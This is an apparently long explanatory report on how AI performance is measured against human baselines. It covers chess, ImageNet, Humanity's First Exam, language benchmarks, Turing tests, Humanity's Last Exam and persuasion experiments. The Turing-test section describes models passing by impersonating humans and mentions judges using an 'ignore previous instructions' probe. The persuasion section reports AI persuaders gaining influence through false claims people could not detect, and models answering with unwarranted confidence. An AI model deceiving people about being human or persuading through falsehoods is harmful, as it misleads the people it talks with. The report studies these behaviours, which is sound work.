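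Changing the human standard from H₁ to H₂ moves the arrival date by (H₂ − H₁)/r years under the straight-line estimate from the invented example, where r is the yearly gain. Chess programs rose from a rating of about 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, or roughly 43 points a year. At that steady rate, they would have reached the average player's rating in about 1973, the professional's in about 1990 and Garry Kasparov's 2851 in about 2005. Choosing the best player rather than the average one therefore delays "human-level chess" by about three decades. The choice mattered much less in speech recognition, because progress was fast and the standards were close. IBM's error rate on Switchboard fell by more than a percentage point a year between 2015 and 2017, so the 0.8-point difference between Microsoft's and IBM's figures for human error moved the date by less than a year.

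Even when the yardstick is the best human in the world, there can be two dates for when AI passed it. In chess, Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but AI Impacts uses 2006 because winning one match doesn't prove that a program is stronger overall. The starting date is less certain because it comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts couldn't find a source for the graph.

The evidence for the other tasks is also uneven. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses for the early programs, which rarely played in rated tournaments. Programs had reached very strong amateur level by 2012, as Bostrom noted, so the last part of the range took only about five of the thirty-odd years. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) bases the beginner date on private conversations with people who write competing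 programs. The upper date is the date of AlphaStar's victory over a player who seems to have ranked 13th in that year's championship series, so the table doesn't cover the top of the human range.

AI crossed the human range much faster in image classification than in other domains, but that range may be artificially short. In the test, a person or program sees a picture and gets five guesses at its category. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases its untrained level on five people, who scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. Its upper level is a single practised annotator with an error rate of 5.1%. Nobody classifies pictures competitively for a living, so there is no equivalent of a chess champion. If thousands of people had trained for years, machines might well have taken longer to overtake the best of them.

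These crossing times bear on an older argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that people occupy a very narrow band on the scale of possible minds. Supporters point out that human brains are nearly identical in design, and some infer that a machine will need little extra development to get from the level of a dull person to that of Einstein. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* offers several kinds of evidence that the band is wide. For example, the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produce at least ten times as much as the least productive. In draughts, a program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, but no program was world-class until 1994.

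AI Impacts is cautious about forecasting from this because most of its well-documented cases are board games, which may be exceptional. The similarity of human brains is also weak evidence about how hard it is to build a better one. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a part would improve it. Harmful mutations might similarly produce large differences between people, however hard it is to engineer intelligence. The historical crossing times would be an even worse guide if AI began to improve in a substantially different way, such as by redesigning itself. Still, they show that a machine can spend decades between the weakest and the strongest human performance, so a forecast of "human-level AI" that doesn't specify which people it means could be decades off even if it is right about the technology.

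### Reporting who took the test

Readers can check a claim of human-level performance only if the people who make it describe the human test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, recommends that developers report how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developer recruited them. Developers should also report the human scores, any differences between the human test and the machine's, and the resources that people could use. Those without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical and offer another point of comparison.

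Saon and colleagues' paper covers much of this, so other researchers could see where its human figure came from. AI companies have recently been less consistent. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading models from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable differences. It looked at how companies report these tests in general, so it doesn't establish how good the human baselines were. It suggests companies could improve their reports fairly easily by copying each other's best practices.

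### DeepMind's proposed sample

Burnell and colleagues limit their sample to adults with an upper secondary education because many real situations require knowledge and skills that people develop fully only in adulthood, usually with the help of formal schooling. Within that group, they want the sample to be demographically representative so that it captures the range of human ability. Participants would get the same instructions, worked examples and answer format as the machine.

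The main advantage of reporting percentiles from a large sample is that readers can compare AI with either the average adult or very able adults. Another recent proposal, *A Definition of AGI*, the source of the AGI Score, instead uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its single standard. That is easier to state, but it doesn't show how many people would meet the standard.

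The education requirement is harder to defend as a standard for people in general. Suppose 20% of adults in a country didn't finish secondary school, and a system outperforms all of them and half of everyone else. It would be at the 50th percentile of DeepMind's sample but the 60th percentile of all adults. The excluded share varies between countries and generations, so the same system could get different results in different places. The requirement is also easy to leave out of a summary. In the blog post announcing the framework, Burnell and colleagues describe the sample in their list of steps only as representative adults.

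A general sample also includes few top performers. In a group of 1,000, only ten people are in the top 1% at chess, and almost certainly none is a grandmaster. A program could reach the 99th percentile and still lose to any serious tournament player. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full scope of human ability, and they want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions from a profile at the 99th percentile.

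Specialised work raises a similar difficulty. Outside countries where Chinese is widely spoken, most adults can't translate a Chinese sentence, so a mediocre translation program would outperform nearly the whole sample but still couldn't replace a translator. Burnell and colleagues don't intend their tests to show whether a system could replace a specialist, and say that developers should also test it on the work it will do. Their sample is probably best suited to faculties such as attention and memory, which every adult uses daily. It is a weaker yardstick for problem solving in mathematics or medicine, where the people worth matching are mostly specialists.

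## Perception of images, video and sound

For many years, researchers measured machine vision mainly by how well programs could name what is in a photograph. Machines appeared to reach human level on this task in 2015, when they beat a human error rate of 5.1%. The best systems of 2026 face quite different tests, but the 2015 claim is still useful to a reviewer because the date when machines caught up depends heavily on which people they had to match and how researchers scored the answers.

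### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs from the internet, which researchers sorted into categories with the help of paid crowd workers. A yearly contest based on it ran from 2010 to 2017. Competitors trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled pictures in 1,000 categories, such as "red fox" and "water bottle", then tested them on 100,000 new pictures.

The usual score was the top-5 error, the share of pictures for which none of a program's five guesses matches the official label. Google's GoogLeNet, the winner in 2014, missed about 6.7% of the 100,000 test pictures. Allowing five guesses makes the test fairer because each picture has only one official label but may show several things. If a photograph of a beagle on a sofa is labelled "sofa", a program that guesses "beagle" first and "sofa" fourth is right under the top-5 score but wrong under the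 stricter top-1 score, which counts only the first guess.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account of the contest, reports that two people took the same test. The 5.1% error rate comes from one of them, Andrej Karpathy.

| | Karpathy | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Practice pictures | 500 | 100 |
| Test pictures | 1,500 | 258 |
| Human top-5 error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
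| GoogLeNet's error on the same pictures | 6.8% | 5.8% |

Both annotators worked from a web page that listed all 1,000 categories with 13 example pictures for each. They averaged about a minute per picture, so Karpathy's work would have taken about 25 hours. Even so, about half of the second annotator's mistakes came from overlooking the right category in the list. Because those mistakes were due to memory or searching rather than eyesight, the 12.0% error rate is weak evidence about how well this person could see.

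Karpathy and GoogLeNet made rather different mistakes. Both were right on 1,352 of the 1,500 pictures, both were wrong on 30, and only one was right on the other 118. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have had an error rate of 2%. According to *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, Karpathy's account of the exercise, the program tended to fail on small objects, abstract images and photographs with filters. He had more trouble with dog breeds and with categories he didn't know were on the list.

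A year later ResNet, a neural network from Microsoft, had an error rate of 3.6%. *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017) compares this with a range of 5% to 10% for people in general. ResNet's rate is also clearly better than Karpathy's, even allowing for his margin of error of about 1.1 points, which comes from labelling only 1,500 pictures. Machines went from 1.6 points behind him to 1.5 points ahead in one year. But Karpathy was one unusually diligent person. If the contest organisers had tested only the second annotator, they would have concluded that machines were already ahead in 2014.

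### The 2020 re-examination

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, repeated the comparison with five trained people over a year. The five first recorded every correct label for each of 40,000 pictures. A person or program could get credit for any of these labels, so nobody had to guess which object the original label referred to. The pictures came from ImageNet and from ImageNetV2, a later set that some of the same researchers had collected in much the same way.

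Under this scoring, only the latest models from 2020 were as good as the best of the five people. That moves the date for matching a highly trained person from 2015 to 2020.

People also kept a lead on the 590 categories that are objects, where their accuracy was 4% higher than the best model's on ImageNet. On ImageNetV2 it was 10% higher according to the conference's abstract, or 11% according to the abstract in Shankar and colleagues' paper. The other 410 categories are mostly animals. If a person and a model tie overall and the person is 4 points ahead on the objects, the model must be about 6 points ahead on the rest (4 × 590 / 410). Much of the machines' success on ImageNet therefore probably comes from being very good at recognizing things like dog breeds, which few people ever learn.

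The contest results up to 2014 show a similar pattern. The organisers took the best result that any entry had achieved in each category, which overstates what any one program could do. Accuracy still averaged only 92.8% on man-made things, compared with 97.0% on natural ones. The best results were perfect in 121 categories, including red foxes and stingrays, but accuracy was as low as 59% in the hardest ones, such as hooks and water bottles. Most people would find it much easier to recognise a water bottle than to tell apart two breeds of terrier. The everyday objects seem the more important half of the test for judging the distance to human level.

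### Errors in the answer key

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) report in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that top-1 accuracy on ImageNet remains the most common score in visual recognition. They relabelled the validation set, which researchers normally use to calculate that score, and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the pictures had more than one correct label, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories.

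A program that saw perfectly and never repeated the labellers' mistakes would score at most about 88% on the original labels. It would probably score lower, since it would sometimes name a different object from the one in the label. A program that scores above 88% must be repeating some of the wrong labels, perhaps because it has learned the labellers' habits from the training pictures. In 2017, the survey *On the Origin of Deep Learning* noted that some of the labels ResNet missed referred to a tiny part of the picture or to the background, and questioned whether further gains on the test were worth pursuing.

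One way researchers have tried to fix this is by correcting the labels. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) used expert labellers and merged overlapping categories so that the remaining mistakes would be real ones. Volkov and colleagues doubt that anyone can correct the labels in one pass, because many problems appear only during labelling. They got their best results from people and language models working together.

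The other approach is to build a harder test from pictures that models get wrong, but this tends to select pictures with wrong labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pictures have wrong labels. A good model disagrees with 45 of those labels and misclassifies 38 of the other 950 pictures. In a test built from all 83 apparent failures, 45 of the labels, more than half, would be wrong.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) checked labels in ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-A, two test sets built from pictures that earlier models got wrong. It estimates that 39% of the labels in one part of ImageNet-Hard were wrong, or 47% after correcting for the annotator's own mistakes. These figures are rough because they rely on one volunteer. The estimate for ImageNet-A is 43%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 16% to 70%. Still, if even a quarter of the labels are wrong, a low score on these tests is poor evidence that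 machines see worse than people.

### Simple questions about pictures in late 2026

Current models can also answer questions about a picture, which requires more than labelling it. The most recent large test of this is Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind launched on 24 November 2026. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, covering 20 of the 23 narrow abilities that Kelly and colleagues identified. Of these prompts, 316 include a picture and the rest are text only. One task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

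Kelly and colleagues wrote the first question in each family, called the seed, between May and June 2026. A seed had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and it had to look absurd for a leading model to fail it. The other three questions in the family change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. All 18 models answered without web search or the ability to run code (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model in everyday use might do better with tools, for example by enlarging part of a picture before counting.

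The exam has three main scores:

- **Pass@1** is the share of prompts that a model answers correctly on a single attempt.
- **Family pass@4** is the share of families that it can solve at least once in four tries.
- **Family pass^4** is the share of families in which it gets all four questions right on all four tries, which means 16 correct answers out of 16.

Suppose a model is tested on two families. It gets all 16 answers right in the first and 15 out of 16 in the second, where it miscounts the mugs in one picture on one try. Its pass@1 is 31/32, or 97%. Its family pass@4 is 100% because it can solve both families, but its family pass^4 is 50% because it solved only one of them on every try.

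In the actual results, each of the five best models had a family pass@4 of 100%, but their family pass^4 scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on family pass^4. On single attempts, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 97.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 96.8%. On family pass^4, Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. The weakest model scored 18.6% on the same measure, though it could solve nearly every family at least once. With only 136 families, Astra's 92.4% has a margin of error of roughly 4 or 5 points, so small differences between models mean little.

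Astra got all 16 answers right in 92.4% of families. If every answer had an independent 2.2% chance of error, it would have done so in only 70% of them (0.978¹⁶). Its errors must therefore be concentrated in about ten of the 136 families, while it is close to perfect on the rest. This is better for users than a small risk of error everywhere, provided they can find out which kinds of question cause the errors.

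Of those questions, 58% include a picture, and visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) attributes 31% of all wrong answers to misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% to miscounting objects. The mix of questions explains some of this concentration, but the models still made about twice as many mistakes per picture question as per text question. If the same split applied to Astra, it would be right on about 97% of the picture questions and nearly 99% of the others.

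Kelly and colleagues also varied how long the models could reason before answering. Extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks, which include arithmetic and following rules step by step. A likely explanation is that a model can recheck a sum in words, but more words won't correct a misread picture. Longer reasoning has been one of the main ways to improve models in mathematics, but it may not improve vision as quickly.

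### How people do on the same questions

Faisal reports that four people answered the seed questions, and that at least three of the four got every seed in the final exam right. They averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models' 96% to 98%, which is surprising for an exam of things that people supposedly find easy. At one point, Kelly and colleagues describe the questions more cautiously, as tasks that a majority of people can complete.

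These scores don't show that the models see better than people, because the human figure covers only the seeds, while the models' scores cover all 544 prompts. The human figure also comes from only four raters, and people get careless when they answer many trivial questions in a row. Someone who miscounts the mugs would usually get it right on a second look. The models' errors on pictures seem harder to correct, since extra reasoning helps so little.

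The 90.8% figure also isn't a human standard for the strictest score. To get one, the same people would have to answer all four questions in each family four times. If their mistakes were independent, they would get all 16 answers right in only 21% of families (0.908¹⁶). The true figure would surely be much higher, because a person who understands one version of a question usually understands the others. But it might well be below Astra's 92.4%, so it isn't safe to assume that people would score 100%.

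The human raters help guard against bad labels. Kelly and colleagues kept only seeds that at least one model had got wrong, much as was done with pictures for ImageNet-Hard. A seed with a wrong official answer would probably have failed the human check, since three of the four raters had to agree with the answer. The top models' perfect family pass@4 scores also suggest that few labels are wrong, because a model would seldom match a wrong official answer even once.

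### Space, video and sound

Spatial reasoning relies mainly on position, direction and path, so the exam's largest group of errors suggests that it is a particular weakness. Leading models' trouble with analogue clocks may be part of the same problem, because people tell the time from the direction of the hands. But both results come from flat pictures. Models could be better or worse at judging whether a wardrobe will fit through a door or how a room looks from the opposite corner, which is harder to test with a single image.

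Neither ImageNet nor Humanity's First Exam includes video, so neither measures how well machines follow events over time. A good video test needs questions that nobody can answer from a single frame, such as which of three cups a ball ended up under. Otherwise it mostly measures recognition of still images. Self-driving cars have to follow moving scenes for hours, and their mass deployment shows that machines can do some of this well. But many of them have lidar as well as cameras, and they need to understand only what matters for driving.

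The telephone-speech tests of 2016 and 2017 carefully compared machines with people, but the latest of those results are nine years old and they cover only words. Hearing also includes telling speakers apart, noticing that someone sounds upset and recognising the crash of a plate in the next room, and a system could fail at all of these even if it transcribed speech perfectly.

### Where machines stand

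| Task | People in the comparison | Position of the best machines |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a photograph in five guesses | One practised annotator | Ahead since 2015 |
| Naming a photograph, with any correct label accepted | The best of five trained people | Level in 2020 |
| The same, for the 590 object categories | Trained people | Behind in 2020 |
| Simple questions, one attempt | Four raters, on the seed questions only | Probably level or ahead in November 2026 |
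| Transcribing telephone calls | Three professional transcribers | Level with some on one test and behind on the other in 2017 |

The best models are therefore probably close to an ordinary adult at answering simple questions about still pictures, though they are weak at counting and spatial judgement. The evidence doesn't support a similar conclusion about perception as a whole.

The speed of progress is harder to judge. Top-5 error on ImageNet fell by about three points between 2014 and 2015, but it couldn't have kept falling at that rate for long, because errors can't fall below zero and the labels are unreliable. Kelly and colleagues launched Humanity's First Exam only in late November 2026, so it is too new to show a trend. Their competition for new questions that models still fail is open until 15 December. If DeepMind adds such questions to the exam, the average score may fall even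 while models improve, making later scores hard to compare with the current ones. Running each new model on the original 544 prompts would measure progress most clearly. DeepMind has kept 432 of them private so that they don't end up in training data.

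## Language and conversation

The best models make fewer mistakes on text than on pictures, and language is probably the domain where machines have overtaken human baselines most often. Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly written harder tests because models did so well on the old ones. It is less clear whether the models understand what they read, because a system can often pass a language test in a way the test's designers didn't intend.

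### GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU

The General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE), released in 2018, gave models a single score for their performance on a varied set of language tasks. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that models passed non-expert humans on GLUE in little more than a year. In response, Wang and colleagues released a harder set of tasks, also called SuperGLUE, in May 2019. In one task, models decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and in another, whether one statement follows from another. Models passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE in less than two years. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) lists an average score of 90.3 for Microsoft's DeBERTa, just above the human baseline of 89.8.

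That half-point lead means very little because the human score was imprecise. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) explains that for six of the ten tasks, crowd workers practised on 30 examples, then five of them answered each of 100 test questions and the majority answer counted. If the majority was right about 90% of the time, each of those six scores has a margin of error of about six points, and the overall average has a margin of about 1.5 points even if the other four human scores were exact. However, a majority of five usually does better than one worker, so DeBERTa may have been further ahead of a typical individual.

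The next widely used test, MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), dates from 2020 and covers a broad range of academic subjects. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models were scoring over 90% on it by early 2025. Crowd workers are a poor comparison for this test because most of them have never studied most of the subjects. Specialists are the natural comparison, but nobody specializes in everything, so an expert baseline has to combine results from specialists in each subject. A model that matches this baseline knows more than any one person, but it is not necessarily better at reading.

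### The Winograd schemas

In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that seemed to need common sense. In the sentence "The ladder wouldn't go through the window because it was too wide", "it" must mean the ladder, but if "wide" becomes "narrow", "it" must mean the window. Grammar doesn't help, because the two sentences have the same structure, and a program that always picks the first noun gets exactly half the answers right. A reader apparently has to know something about ladders and windows. These pairs are called Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, whose program for talking about blocks had encouraged some of Lighthill's colleagues.

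For seven years, programs did no better than guessing on the Winograd Schema Challenge. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first system to beat chance, in 2018, got 57.1% of the original 285 examples right, about 20 more than guessing would. A year later, a language model called RoBERTa reached 90.1%, roughly the human level, after extra training. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that several systems had passed 90% by 2019 after training on problems of this kind.

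Machines are unlikely to have acquired common sense in one year. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* argues that the test has weaknesses that a system without human-level intelligence can exploit. For example, a model trained on a vast amount of text may have learned that "too narrow" often describes openings such as windows and doors. It could then answer correctly without being able to tell whether a particular ladder would fit through a particular window.

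Researchers have suggested making the program choose the right explanation for its answer from a list. But good schemas are already hard to write, and this would make writing them harder. If programs explained their answers in their own words, people would have to judge the explanations, and the test would lose its main advantage, which is that anyone can mark it.

### Turing tests with current models

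Conversation is harder to prepare for than a fixed set of questions. In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, then says which is the person. The machine passes if judges can't reliably tell. Many later writers instead say it passes if judges are right no more than about 70% of the time. But *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the 70% figure comes from a separate prediction Turing made about five-minute conversations with machines around the year 2000.

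*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gives the full account of the best-known recent experiments, which first appeared in 2025. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human whom the judge had to identify. The judge had up to five minutes to chat with the human and the machine on a split screen.

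Some of the models received only minimal instructions to convince the judge that they were human, along with some background, such as recent news. Others were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. They also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges could spot a weak machine. The table shows how often judges took the machine for the person.

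| System | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) with the persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B (Meta) with the persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal instructions | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI), minimal instructions | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 and LLaMa passed only when given a persona. With minimal instructions, both did worse than the people they were competing with. Judges were still right only 64% of the time about GPT-4.5 and 62% about LLaMa, so both models would have met the standard that people often attribute to Turing, which is that judges are right no more than 70% of the time.

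Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. If they couldn't distinguish it from a person, the figure would be close to 50%, so there was a real difference between GPT-4.5 and the human participants, and judges drew the wrong conclusion from it. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, discuss an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 also scored above 50%, and argue that such a result means the experiment was not performed correctly. Another explanation is that judges had a mistaken idea of how people chat. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they typed something bizarre or told the other side to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried this.

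### Stricter tests and later replications

Rahimov and colleagues also object that participants switched between judging and being judged, earned no bonus for a correct verdict, and typically exchanged only about eight messages per conversation. Nearly a quarter of the verdicts on ELIZA were wrong, which suggests that some judges weren't trying very hard. In Rahimov and colleagues' own version, each participant had one role and had to pass a short quiz on the instructions. Both the judge and the human responder earned a bonus if the judge was right. A language model that passed a simple two-minute test failed this version.

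In a study with no time limit, people identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine 97% of the time. That model is older than GPT-4.5, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in their results comes from the extra time.

Jones and Bergen repeated their experiment with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations to test the effect of time. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that judges took GPT-5 for the person 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. The five-minute limit was therefore not the main reason the models passed. But a longer conversation doesn't necessarily make judges try harder, so the objection about motivation still has some force.

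Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a Turing test in Finnish, a language with much less training data than English. They expected the model to fail, partly because everyday Finnish differs so much from the formal written language. In each of 36 games, a judge asked at least three questions and saw answers from a person and from OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 side by side. The researchers scored the final verdicts with an identification ratio:

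(correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

The ratio is 1 if every judge is right and 0 if they do no better than chance. With 17 correct verdicts, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided, the ratio was 0.03, so the model passed. But 36 games leave a margin of error of about 0.33, so the result is compatible with judges being right about twice as often as they are wrong. The test also covered only conversation in Finnish, and a model could do much worse in the many languages that have far less written material.

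The judges often wrongly took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. When they relied on style, they were wrong clearly more often than right, but they did somewhat better when they asked about memories, feelings and tastes. An earlier test among rock climbers showed a similar weakness. The model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

Segersven and Henttonen also changed how the model got its persona. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the participants got and had it write its own instructions, adding only a rule about the length of its answers. Bergen remarks in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models can appear human but may not be so good at working out what that takes. The newer model apparently could work it out, at least well enough for this test.

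Bergen also says there that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, which seems right. In his experiments, judges tended to take typos and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person, so a model had to give much less knowledgeable answers than it could have. The results are good evidence that machines can write like people in short text conversations, but weak evidence about how well they reason.

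### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam tests specialist knowledge, which those judges seldom asked about. It has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks for all the closed syllables in a verse of Biblical Hebrew, according to recent research on a medieval pronunciation. DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam is almost the opposite, with simple questions that need no special knowledge.

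Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models. A question went forward only if the models got it wrong or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that met this condition. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped improve the questions, and the organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set.

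An ordinary human baseline would be almost meaningless here. Most adults would know hardly any of the answers, and even a professor of ornithology would probably struggle outside a few subjects. The useful comparison is again with a panel of specialists who each answer questions in their own field. Phan and colleagues say a high score would indicate expert-level performance on closed questions, which have a single answer that can be checked, but would not be enough to show that a model could do research on its own or that it was AGI.

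When the exam came out in early 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and GPT-4o 2.7%. About 14% of the questions include a picture. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini couldn't read images, so they took only the text questions, scoring 8.5% and 13.4%. These figures aren't directly comparable with o1's. Scores from models that can search the web or run code also need a separate category, because they measure research skills as well as knowledge. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. The 2025 scores are a starting point for measuring progress, but they are weak evidence of what models know in late 2026.

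The filtering makes even the initial scores hard to interpret. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options, so someone who guessed those and left the rest blank could get almost 5%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower because the exam consists of questions that models tend to get wrong.

Filtering can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two equally good models each know the answers to a random half of 1,000 questions, and the examiners keep only the 500 that the first model misses. The first model scores zero on the finished exam and the second scores about 50%. Real models tend to miss the same questions, so the effect is smaller, but some of the early gains over the models used for filtering may not reflect progress. Phan and colleagues warn against reading much into small changes near zero.

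### Persuading people

Knowledge also helps change people's minds. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, then rated it again. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved people's ratings compared with the control group, and how many points further AI moved them.

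| Human persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Representative sample of British adults | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters had favourable conditions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

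In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. But the canvassers had to work by text, and they might do better face to face.

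Most of AI's advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. As with AlphaStar, whether the machine is better depends on whether speed counts as part of the skill. Speed does count for anyone who wants to win votes or raise money, but the result doesn't show that AI constructs better arguments than a champion debater.

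The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically insignificant 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

### False claims and misplaced confidence

The same experiments give some evidence about truthfulness. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect and the number of accurate claims for only 75%, so false claims seem to have helped too. The people being persuaded could hardly tell, as the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had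 lied or made things up.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Whether AI is more truthful than people therefore depends on the model, and a model's persuasiveness does not indicate how honest it is.

A truthful system should also recognise when it doesn't know something. Phan and colleagues asked each model how confident it was in its answers to Humanity's Last Exam, then calculated the typical gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model reported 90% confidence in every answer but got only 10% right, the gap would be 80 points. The gaps ranged from 73 points for DeepSeek-R1 to 89 for GPT-4o, so the models gave wrong answers with great confidence.

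This probably exaggerates how overconfident the models normally are. Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in ten of the answers it is 90% sure of, so a test that keeps only its mistakes will make it look very overconfident. The models are also from early 2025, and no people answered the same questions for comparison. Experts can be overconfident too, especially just outside their own field, but a person asked about hummingbird tendons would usually say "I don't know", and these models seldom gave any such warning.

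### Fluency, knowledge, comprehension and truthfulness

Machines are closest to people in fluency. The best models can pass for ordinary adults in short English text conversations, and the Finnish result suggests that this isn't limited to English. They have broader academic knowledge than any individual, although a specialist may still know more about a narrow topic.

Comprehension is harder to judge because a system can get the right answer by a shortcut, as the Winograd schemas showed. The best current evidence probably comes from the text questions in Humanity's First Exam, which come in varied versions that make shortcuts harder. GPT-6.2 Astra seems to get nearly all of them right, so it is hard to deny that it understands short, simple questions in a practical sense. It may not understand longer texts as well, since machine translations in 2018 that held up sentence by sentence fell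 short over whole articles.

The evidence is weakest for truthfulness, which may well be where the remaining gap matters most. People can't rely on a fluent and knowledgeable system if they can't tell which of its claims are false, and the persuasion experiments suggest that they usually can't. A single score for language will mostly measure fluency and knowledge, because those abilities have the most tests.

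## Games and unfamiliar environments

Games have clear rules and a score, and the popular ones have thousands of ranked players to compare a machine with. In chess, for example, the result shows who is better, so nobody has to judge whether a player understood the position. Researchers could therefore measure machines against people in games long before they had good tests of language. They started with board games, in which both players see everything, and later added games with hidden cards or continuous action.

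| Game | Year | Program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts (checkers) | 1994 | Chinook, University of Alberta | Won the man-machine world title when the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew through illness |
| Chess | 1997 | Deep Blue, IBM | Beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov |
| Go | 2016 | AlphaGo, Google DeepMind | Beat Lee Sedol by four games to one |
| Poker | 2017 | Libratus, Carnegie Mellon University | Beat four professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em |
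| StarCraft II | 2018 | AlphaStar, Google DeepMind | Beat two professionals |

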